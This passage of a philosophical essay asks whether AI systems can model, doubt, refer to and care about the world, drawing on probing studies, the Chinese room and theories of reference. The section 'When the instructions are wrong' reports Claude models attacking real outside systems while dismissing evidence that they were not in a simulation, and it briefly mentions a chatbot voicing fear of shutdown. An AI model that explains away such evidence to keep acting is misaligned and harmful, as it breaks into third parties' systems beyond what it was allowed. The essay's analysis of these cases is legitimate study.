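- NORTH stands for 27.
- SOUTH stands for 18.
- The remaining steps are to add the two and print the result.

If the farmer had forgotten to give SOUTH a value, the program could detect this and prompt for one, which is a useful self-correction. But if ten sheep get out of the south field, SOUTH still stands for 18, and the program's description of itself remains accurate.

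*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes Smith's subject as programs that know about their own text and "the context in which they are executed". That context consists of records like these and doesn't include the field. Smith acknowledged that the version he had built was "limited and rather introspective". He thought that full reflection includes reasoning about one's situation in the world, and his version left out sensors entirely.

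There is a deeper reason self-inspection doesn't lead to doubt about the world. Smith observed that the internal records programmers read when debugging are "always true", because they are part of what makes the program run. A count of sheep can be wrong in a way that those records can't, because the count isn't part of what keeps the sheep in the field. A program that examines only its own records never encounters this kind of error.

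### Finding a board inside a network

Mitchell said in her talk on Smith that AI doesn't currently have a world model, meaning an ability to conceptualise the world and ourselves in it. But there is good evidence that neural networks can have world models in the narrower sense of mirroring something and using the result. Much of the early evidence came from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap.

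In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without showing it a board or any rules. They then trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal numbers which discs were where. The probe was right about nearly every square, which is evidence of mirroring. When they altered the internal numbers so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is evidence of use. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was easier to read if the probe labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

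Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such a network would also rely on the board when it learned something new. They trained networks of several designs on 20 million games, and the networks' top-ranked moves were then legal more than 99% of the time. Next, they gave the networks new tasks with only 100 examples each. In each task, they assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, so two lists of moves leading to the same board had the same label. A network that relied on the board should carry the label over from one list to the other.

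On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the design behind most LLMs) trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This is understandable, because their training rewarded them only for predicting moves, and such boards are nearly interchangeable for that purpose.

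However, the trained transformer seems to have had a partial record of the board, which it used for some purposes and not others. When Vafa and colleagues taught it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. They also cite a 2024 analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello network, a collection of rules of thumb instead of one coherent model. None of these experiments tests doubt or correction, because none gave the network a way to detect that its board was wrong.

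### Orbits with and without forces

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next, which it learned to do almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, which depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

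F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict the size of the gravitational force. They then used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 × m₁, which doesn't include distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

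They also gave three LLMs from 2025 a few force values from each orbit and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But those models are now out of date, and they weren't told that the values were forces, which a physicist would want to know first.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the transformer's failure to the way it received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to find a force that depends on distance.

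Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates. During training, they added small random errors to the past positions to make the networks less sensitive to errors in their own predictions, and they varied how many past positions each network could use. Then they measured how well a probe could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the networks' internal numbers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

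| Past positions the network could see | Fit for force | Fit for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same design learned a more Newtonian model when it saw a short stretch of the past and a more Keplerian one when it saw a long stretch. The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions. This weakens the idea that a network has no world model if it doesn't represent forces, since planets move in ellipses, or very nearly.

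But the researchers built part of Newton's physics into the network's design by having it predict each position from the previous two, which are enough only if the law of motion has a certain form. Every planet in their data also orbited an identical sun, so the network never had to infer a mass, whereas the suns in the earlier experiment varied tenfold. The probes show mirroring, but they don't show directly that the network used the force to make its predictions, although with only two positions to go on it must have used something much like the force.

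Neither experiment tested whether a network could doubt its own model. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier could suppose that astronomers had left something out. A network trained only to continue orbits has no way to raise that possibility. Training reduces its errors, but a separate algorithm makes the corrections, and they stop when training stops.

### Knowing when not to answer

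LLMs can at least put doubts into words. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Models gain points for right answers and lose points for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, which means the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

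The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in autumn 2026 was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. If a model with that rate and an imaginary one with a rate of 59% each answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the first would give wrong answers to 12 of the other 300 and the second to 177.

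A low rate can be evidence of doubt, but only if the model also gets a good number of answers right, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In June 2026 the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that answers most questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest is more impressive, because it must have some way of telling which questions it can answer. A high rate doesn't show that a model can't tell, because it may have learned that guessing can raise its score, as in an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers.

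Developers may have produced this caution by rewarding the model for declining to answer, but that doesn't show that the model lacks deference. Students learn not to guess from exams that deduct marks, and we don't call their doubts fake. We can learn more from what the caution responds to. Suppose a model declines to say when a small town's bridge opened. If we show it the local newspaper's report of the ceremony, it should answer. If we add that the paper later withdrew the report, it should hesitate again. A model that had only learned to decline obscure questions wouldn't change its reply in this way.

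Passing this further test would be good evidence that a model represents its beliefs as possibly wrong. It would be little evidence about whether the model tries to correct them, because someone who cared about when the bridge opened would try to find out, and the test scores only whether the model answers or declines.

### When the instructions are wrong

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and the models were on the real internet.

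The models came across a lot of evidence that the system was real and tended to dismiss or misread it. When researchers later showed one of the models the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, it was much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. So the model could tell the difference, but during the task it seems to have read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

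Office workers can make a similar mistake in a fire drill. If the manager has announced a drill for eleven o'clock and the alarm rings at eleven, someone who smells smoke may think it is part of the drill. If asked on any other day what the smell of smoke means, the same person would say there is a fire. During the drill, they defer to the announcement instead of to what is happening in the building. Since people do this too, the incidents don't show that the models were incapable of deferring to the world, only that they failed to do so when it mattered.

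The model that dismissed the evidence sometimes noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. This was sensible to consider for finishing the task, but whether the surroundings were real mattered a great deal to the people who owned the systems. A different model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided that it was in a copy of the internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so the one stop is weak evidence of deference.

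Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later regretted making such a strong claim based on what the models had written. The same caution applies to a model's expressions of doubt, which may not reflect what is guiding its actions.

When researchers recreated one of the incidents, newer models did better but still sometimes took harmful actions. Each time they did, they first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do if they were wrong. Developers could also train a model to stop whenever it sees signs of the real internet. It would then behave well in such tests without having a general habit of checking what it has been told.

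A better test would use a discrepancy that the training hadn't covered, in a task where checking would cause a delay. Suppose someone tells an AI agent that a warehouse is empty and asks it to test the sprinklers, but the delivery records show that 200 boxes of books arrived that morning. An agent that stopped to find out whether the books were still there would be recognizing that its instructions could be wrong and trying to correct them before it acted. We still wouldn't know whether the agent cared that the books might get wet.

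## Can a system's words be about the world if it cares about nothing?

If an AI agent reports that a warehouse is empty when it holds 200 boxes of books, the report seems to be false about that warehouse, whether or not the agent cares about the books. This poses a problem for Haugeland's view that thinking about a thing requires a commitment to getting it right. Several philosophers of language argue that words can refer to things with much less than commitment, and that a language model's words may already meet the requirements.

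### The man with the rule books

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument against machine understanding. Searle imagined himself alone in a room, where people pass him pieces of paper covered in Chinese characters. He can't read Chinese and doesn't even know that the characters form questions. But he has rules, written in English, for matching the shapes on each paper to other shapes, which he copies out and passes back. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside think he understands them. Searle's argument has three steps:

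1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

He concluded that a program's symbols "have only a syntax but no semantics", a line quoted in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*.

Haugeland replied that the man is only the processor, which nobody had expected to understand Chinese. In an interview with Pagondiotis, he listed the system's other parts as a way to take in and send out sentences, a store of common-sense facts, and a set of rules. Searle answered such replies by saying that he could memorise the rules and the facts, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand a word. But this assumes that he would be aware of any understanding his rule-following produced, and his critics deny that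 he would be.

Searle's argument applies to any program, however well it performs, whereas Haugeland blamed the failure of the old systems on particular things they couldn't do. He took an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation: "The box was in the pen." A translator who knows the usual size of boxes will choose the word for a playpen. But if the sentence before it is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. The old programs failed at this and language models usually don't, so Haugeland's remaining objection is that computers don't give a damn. Searle's argument doesn't support that objection, because it doesn't mention caring.

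### Distances between words

In the Nonzero article, the journalist Robert Wright argues that LLMs have defeated the Chinese room. Searle said that programs have no semantics, but an LLM represents each word by a long list of numbers that reflects what the word means. Wright gives a simplified version with two numbers, the first for how deadly an animal is and the second for how fast:

- rattlesnake (8, 3)
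- tiger (10, 10)
- scorpion (5, 2)

The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so the distances reflect some of the animals' similarities. A real model uses thousands of numbers for each word. Wright suggests "understanding" should mean processing information in broadly the way brains do when people understand something. He thinks a system with a map of words like this meets part of that definition, and that Searle's rule books, which had no map, do not.

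However, Searle could work through an LLM's multiplications by hand, given enough paper and a few thousand years per word. The map would be in his books, and he still wouldn't know that any of it concerned tigers. So the map doesn't refute the thought experiment, but it does strengthen Haugeland's reply, because the system as a whole now contains something much more like knowledge of animals than a list of shapes.

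Another problem with the map is that, without the labels, the same three pairs of numbers could describe three flats by their rent and floor. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, recall the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words and never to a thing. Thousands of dimensions would rule out most rival readings, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that matching structure can't be enough for reference, because such matches are too easy to find.

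Wright points out that many models can now use a camera. If you point your phone at an apple and ask what it is, the model will output "apple", which connects the word to the fruit. But the model may also give the same output for a wax apple. As with the walker who took a cow for a deer, we need some reason to count this as a mistake.

### A bat in the window

One view is that speakers' intentions supply the reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

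1. Any expression could have many different meanings, and it takes a speaker's intentions to settle which one it has on a given occasion.
2. LLMs have no intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs of LLMs have no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said was false. Her surroundings and her listeners' interpretation both fit the sports equipment, so her intention must be what makes "bat" mean the animal.

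In one variation, Sita has only overheard the sentence and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. If she then reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, she borrows that speaker's meaning and may not know what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare. In another variation, she can see the object but can't tell which kind of bat it is, so it would be odd for her to say the sentence.

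The argument is also meant to cover words less ambiguous than "bat", as most words are. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and conventions differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about the trunk of a car in Britain, so which English a speaker is using must depend on her intention.

Such an intention needn't be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita has two concepts, one for the animals and one for the equipment, and that her intention consists in the first concept having led her to speak. They deny that an LLM has anything similar. Software cuts the text into tokens that often don't correspond to words, and "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever it means. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to represent that its numbers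 stand for language.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the network does this by replacing each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for the words in its context. It learns how to set the weights during training.

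Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for animals and one for sport, and "bat" starts at (5, 5). If the nearby word "cave" is at (9, 1) and the network gives the two words equal weight, "bat" moves to (7, 3). If the nearby word is instead "umpire", at (1, 9), "bat" moves to (3, 7). Real networks do this many times, with far more numbers, and the result affects what they write next. So an LLM seems to have two internal states for "bat", which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita.

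They could reply that vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in endless ways, but so can the activity in Sita's brain. They assume that her concepts already have meanings, which is what a theory of aboutness has to explain.

They also point out that the software picks each token partly at random, so a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question. This may show that the model has no settled opinion, but it doesn't show that the answers are meaningless, because two answers can contradict each other only if they mean something.

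An LLM asked whether any mammals can fly may answer that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer. On their view, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the reading most likely to teach us something. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people gain knowledge from it. The position is consistent, but a long conversation makes it harder to hold. If we go on to ask what bats eat and how they find their way in the dark, the model will keep talking about the animal without our help. Grindrod mentions a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson that later events, such as the rest of a conversation, can help determine what a word referred to. If so, the model's later answers could settle what "bat" meant in its first.

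### Peano and the ants

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to LLMs. They imagine that some ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand while a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

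The ants haven't said anything. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He can do this because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches still say something false if they point to an elm and call it a beech. They leave it to experts to know which trees the word applies to. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is roughly this:

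1. A speaker's word can refer to something because of the word's history in a community, even if the speaker has never encountered the thing and has false beliefs about it.
2. LLMs learn from words that have such histories.
3. So if an LLM belongs to the community, its words can refer in the same way.

They are unconvinced by the usual reasons for doubting that LLMs belong, but they don't claim to have shown that LLMs do. They also leave open whether an LLM *itself* refers to anything when its words do.

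Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to Peano. This is persuasive, but Izzy, unlike an LLM, wants to get out, and Haugeland would notice that difference. The example shows that words can refer to things the speaker has never perceived, but not that they can refer when nothing matters to the speaker.

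Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, also thought that reference requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a very thin intention of this kind may be necessary, one that even a small child could have. But the aardvark example shows only that a new intention can break the link with earlier uses. The link may hold unless something breaks it, in which case an LLM would need no special intention to keep it.

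Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings. In their main example, a bank refuses a customer, Lucie, a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but they don't answer her question. A better answer is that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Trained on different examples, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political views.

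For names, they propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text with that name came from stories about a famous boxer, then under this proposal a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. An externalist could say that the source that counts is the customer's file, but the theory would then have to include what a system reads after training.

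Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that causes are everywhere and most effects don't represent anything. As with the thermometer, a chain of causes doesn't by itself explain how errors are possible.

### Why people keep using a word

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language does explain this, and Grindrod applies it to LLMs. In Millikan's view, a word survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. People keep saying "It's raining" because their hearers form true beliefs about the weather and take umbrellas. The function of the words is to produce such beliefs, though they can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump. This function comes from the words' history, so they can mean something without anyone having a particular thought each time they are used.

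A new use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why it has appeared again. The ants' trail fails this test because it is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one also fails, because it captures too little about why people use words when they do. An LLM has analysed enough of the history of words to pass. But this looks like a difference of degree, and it isn't clear how much a program has to capture before its words become meaningful.

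Grindrod also draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished two kinds of people who use a name. *Producers* know the thing named and can recognise it, so they can add to what the community knows about it. *Consumers* rely on information from others when they use the name. For example, Tom's neighbours are producers of his name, while someone who has only read about him in the parish newsletter is a consumer. If Tom moves away, the neighbours will notice, but the reader will go on saying that he lives there until told otherwise.

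Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still talk about him. Grindrod concludes that LLMs use names meaningfully but only ever as consumers, who depend on people to keep the names connected to things. This may be too strict for a model that learns to recognise Tom through a camera. Grindrod also leaves some cases unsettled, such as what "that" refers to when a model can't point at anything.

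Most importantly, Grindrod distinguishes meaningful words from meaningful thoughts. He doubts that LLMs meet the usual conditions for having thoughts about the world, but he denies that failing to meet them would make their words meaningless.

### Training a model to be right

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a bolder claim, which is that some of LLM's *internal states* are about the world. They separate five things that people call "grounding". Words or other representations may be connected to:

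- the things they stand for (*referential* grounding)
- perception and movement (*sensorimotor*)
- other words (*relational*)
- what another speaker means (*communicative*)
- a store of knowledge (*epistemic*).

They argue that only referential grounding gets us out of the Chinese dictionary, because the other kinds mostly connect one representation to another. Referential grounding requires that a system's states carry information about a thing in the world, through some chain of causes, and that a history of learning or selection has given those states the function of carrying that information.

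LLMs can meet the first condition through text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. The second condition is harder, because a model that only learns to predict the next token has a function that concerns words. But developers usually also train models with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, partly by how truthful they are, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of saying what is true, so that a false answer is a failure by a standard outside language.

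Sight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In their view, a text-only model trained in this way can be grounded, while CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, is not, because its training did not give it the function of being right about the world.

Grindrod finds it odd that human feedback should be decisive, because models could already write impressively before developers used it. This objection is weaker now that developers do much more training after the prediction stage. A more serious problem is that the feedback rewards answers the raters prefer, whether or not they are true. Suppose all the raters mistakenly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and so prefer answers that say it is. A model that gives this answer has failed if its function is to tell the truth but succeeded if its function is to satisfy the raters, and its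 training would be the same in both cases.

Developers can avoid some of this by using tasks with an independent check, such as writing code that has to run. But Haugeland could say that the raters' mistake counts as a mistake only because they were trying to get the facts right and would change their rankings if they learned they were wrong. On this view, the model's standard of truth comes from people's commitment, even if the model has none of its own.

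Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim a grounded model understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but nobody thinks the cells know what edges are. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would allow a model to be wrong about the world, and anything that understands the world must be able to be wrong about it.

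Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to treating reference as a single link between a word and a thing. We judge that people are talking about Paris because they can do many things with the name, such as distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls this pattern a "referential profile". Such patterns leave traces in text, which training turns into numerical relations across an LLM's weights and internal states. Rhee concludes that LLMs may have a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding. If so, reference would seem to come in degrees, since one profile can be much richer than another.

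Luke is a problem for this view, because he has hardly any profile for Peano and still refers to him. A profile may show how well someone can use a reference, rather than whether they have one. But Rhee includes accepting corrections, and a system that changed its mind about Paris when it met good evidence would be doing some of what Haugeland asked of a thinker.

### Dennett's shopping list

Many of these arguments assume that people's thoughts have a meaning of their own, while anything in a machine can at most get its meaning from people. Dennett rejected this assumption. In an article with Haugeland, he compares a shopping list on paper with one the shopper has memorised. Both guide what she buys, and he holds that whatever stores the items in her brain has "exactly the same status" as the ink.

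Dennett also imagines taking a man called Jones to another planet, where animals called schmorses look just like horses. He thought there need be no deeper fact about whether Jones, on seeing one, wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, just as there is none about the coin detector on its first day in Panama.

Dennett could accept that Sita meant the animal and explain this by what else she says and does, such as phoning an animal rescue service. But then an LLM that goes on to discuss echolocation could also have meant the animal.

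The article lists Haugeland among those who shared Dennett's doubts about original intentionality. In an interview with Pagondiotis almost 20 years later, Haugeland said he had introduced the term so that people could ask whether only minds could have original intentionality. By then he was defending a form of it that depends on responsibility.

The shopping list suggests how Haugeland could answer Dennett. If the list says "milk" and the shopper needs oil, neither the list nor her memory can correct itself, so Dennett is right that the two are alike. But the shopper can notice the mistake when she gets home, and go back. Haugeland could agree that nothing stored in her brain has original meaning by itself, but say that the whole person has it because she takes responsibility for correcting what she has stored. This would also fit his reply to Searle.

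Haugeland argued that intentionality of one's own requires commitment. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues the reverse, that commitment requires intentionality of one's own, and concludes that LLMs can't make commitments or be morally responsible because they have only derived intentionality. If each had to come before the other, nobody could acquire either. Children acquire both, so the two presumably develop together. In that case, we can't show that LLMs lack one just by assuming that they lack the other.

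### What would commitment add?

The externalists' arguments create a difficulty for Haugeland:

1. Words can refer to things because of their history in a community.
2. A system can use words with that history without being committed to anything.
3. So a system's words can be about the world without any commitment on its part.

He would do better to say that the agent's report that the warehouse is empty is about the warehouse derivatively, as a book might be, than to reject the conclusion outright. If he rejected it, the report would not be false, and it would be hard to explain what was wrong with it. The derivative view is compatible with most of what Mandelkern and Linzen say, since they argue only that LLMs' *words* refer.

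The problem with this reply is that Luke's use of "Peano" is borrowed too, as is most of what anyone says about uranium or Aristotle. If borrowed reference doesn't count as thinking about something, people think about far less than we suppose. Haugeland could say that Luke's thoughts count because other people are committed to getting Peano right. But an LLM has learned from the same people, so he would need another reason to exclude it.

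The alternative is to accept the conclusion and say that commitment provides something more than reference, namely the capacity to be mistaken and not just to produce false statements. Suppose vandals turn a signpost round, so that it sends walkers to the wrong village. The sign is wrong, but nobody thinks the post has made a mistake. If a guide sends them the wrong way, she has made a mistake, and she can realise it and run after them.

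This seems the better choice, but it makes Haugeland's case against AI much narrower. He would have to allow that an LLM can produce true and false statements about the world, and could object only that the LLM doesn't hold itself to them. Someone who wants accurate directions might reasonably ask why that matters if most of the statements are true.

Evans's distinction between producers and consumers suggests an answer. If every article about a small town came from a language model trained on earlier articles, and nobody who knew the town ever read them, the town's name would still refer to the town. But after the town's bridge closed, the articles would still include it in driving directions. The history of a name can preserve what it refers to, but keeping the articles up to date requires somebody to check the bridge and correct them if they are wrong.

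## What would it take for a machine to care?

A council engineer who inspects a bridge usually minds if her records are wrong. Haugeland and Smith both held that computers don't mind anything. This could mean that no machine cares yet, which a single new machine could disprove. It could also mean that no computer could ever care. Defending this much stronger claim requires an argument that caring depends on something no computer can have.

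### So far, or in principle?

Haugeland sometimes said that machines don't yet care and sometimes that they can't. In 1979 he wrote that computers have no personality "at present". In 2006 he told Pagondiotis he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility. But in Tao Ruspoli's documentary about Heidegger, which *Do ogregores give a damn?* (2023) transcribes, he described giving a damn as something AI "has so far failed to come up with". Only the 2006 claim rules out future machines, and it rested on his weak argument that computers can't refuse their instructions.

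Smith seems to have thought that AI researchers were taking the wrong approach, not that machines could never be genuinely intelligent. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his view that neither deep learning nor any proposal "yet advanced" will lead to genuine intelligence. But he also expected that people would soon have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design".

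In the same talk, Mitchell quotes the British philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." Her remark matches Haugeland's view of what machines lack, but it isn't very reassuring. Ivy can take over a garden without caring about anything, and a program with a badly chosen goal can do harm whether or not the goal matters to it.

Whether a machine could ever care depends on what caring requires. Philosophers and other writers have suggested a living body, a place among people who hold one another to account, a life that can end, or just a goal that organises behaviour. The kind of machine that would qualify differs greatly from one condition to the next.

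### A body that has to keep itself going

When a robot vacuum's battery runs low, the robot heads for its charger. If it gets stuck on the way, it sits under the sofa until someone finds it, and after an hour on the charger it works as well as before. A mouse, by contrast, has to eat to rebuild a body that is constantly breaking down. If it finds no food for a few days, it dies and can't be revived.

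The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which the biologist Francisco Varela helped to found, bases caring on this difference. A living thing makes and repairs its own parts, including the ones that do this work, a process Varela and Humberto Maturana called autopoiesis. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Sugar, for example, is food to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive.

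Durt, Froese and Fuchs mention this difference in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* when they discuss LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told an engineer it had a "very deep fear" of being shut down. They regard the answer as a cliché, familiar from the film *2001*, in which the computer HAL 9000 pleads for its life. Machines "cannot literally die", they write, and can only break or be shut down for good. They cite an earlier essay by Froese, who argues in its title that life is precious because it is precarious. But they are mainly explaining how language models produce convincing text, and they say they aren't looking for something that computers could never replicate.

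In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) follows Dennett in crediting a system with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what it needs, provided this helps to predict its behaviour. Chatbots do well on beliefs. ChatGPT told him that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, and that a fan who wanted to see the place should go to Berdychiv. But Frankish thinks our desires come from the needs of beings that have to sustain and reproduce themselves, and an LLM has no need that informing or warning us would meet. He concludes that LLMs are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

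However, much of what people care about does nothing to keep them alive. A hunger striker starves herself to change a law, and the chemistry student cares about her missing 0.8 grams even though they don't threaten her health. Caring may have begun in animals with survival and later spread to things like laws and flasks, but it might also arise in some other way. Having a body to maintain doesn't seem to be enough, either. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble food but can't feed them, and nothing suggests that they care about the mistake.

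This account excludes today's computers, which depend on people to maintain them and lose nothing by being switched off overnight. But engineers might one day build a machine that it wouldn't exclude, one that has to find materials and remake its own parts in order to continue.

### A place among people who answer to one another

Other philosophers think machines lack a relationship with other speakers. Lemelin lists Jacob Browning's *Personhood and AI* among the works that argue LLMs don't understand because they lack sociality. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) develops a social account from the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people in conversation keep score of what each has vouched for.

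Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last train leaves at 11:40. She has committed herself to that claim, so Ben can ask how she knows, repeat it on her authority, and blame her if she is wrong and he misses the train. If a chatbot gives him the same time, he can still check it and complain to the company, but the chatbot hasn't vouched for anything. It may apologise for a mistake, but it loses nothing by doing so and may give the next passenger the same wrong answer. Fenoglio calls such communication asymmetric because only the human side judges what is correct and takes responsibility for the result.

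On this view, being able to make a commitment depends on holding a certain position, not on skill. A spectator who spots every foul is still not the referee. Fenoglio therefore holds that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and that more capable models come no closer to satisfying it. Fenoglio denies that better engineering alone could produce commitment, but leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

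This account seems to describe responsibility more than caring. A parliament could pass a law allowing people to sue a chatbot, and nothing inside the chatbot would change. A man whose village has shunned him and no longer gives his word any weight may still care a great deal about whether he is right.

A defender could reply that someone is answerable only if penalties hurt. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) discusses an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that makes this explicit. They claim that a speaker must be open to sanctions to assert something, and that a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. They conclude that LLMs can't assert anything, since nothing is good or bad for an LLM. But if answerability depends on penalties that hurt, the social account can't explain caring by itself. We would first need to know how anything could be bad for a machine.

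### A life that can run out

Haugeland looked for his answer in Heidegger, who thought that people care about things because their existence is an issue for them, and that this has to do with existence being finite. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) illustrates the idea with a woman anxiously looking up her symptoms at three in the morning. The program that later diagnoses her diabetes may be right, but it has no future that depends on the diagnosis. Similarly, a computer can calculate how much fuel an aeroplane has left, but it does not care where its own electricity will come from.

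The argument is that finite lives make choices matter. Someone with endless time could learn every trade in turn and put off mending a quarrel for a thousand years. Because our time is limited, choosing one thing means giving up others, and some mistakes can't be put right.

An immortal could care about things too. She could lose a mortal friend, and if she promised to visit him on Tuesday and forgot, she would have broken her promise even though she would live forever. Many mortals also care about things, such as whether their bread rises, without thinking about death.

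Haugeland's reading of Heidegger partly avoids this objection, because he took "death" to mean the collapse of a way of life rather than the end of an organism. People understand who they are and what things are for through their way of life. For example, many newspaper compositors who had spent decades setting metal type lost their trade when papers switched to computers. They were still alive, but they could no longer be compositors, and their eye for a well-spaced line of type no longer had a use. Scientists face something similar in a crisis, when they may have to give up the laws they have relied on.

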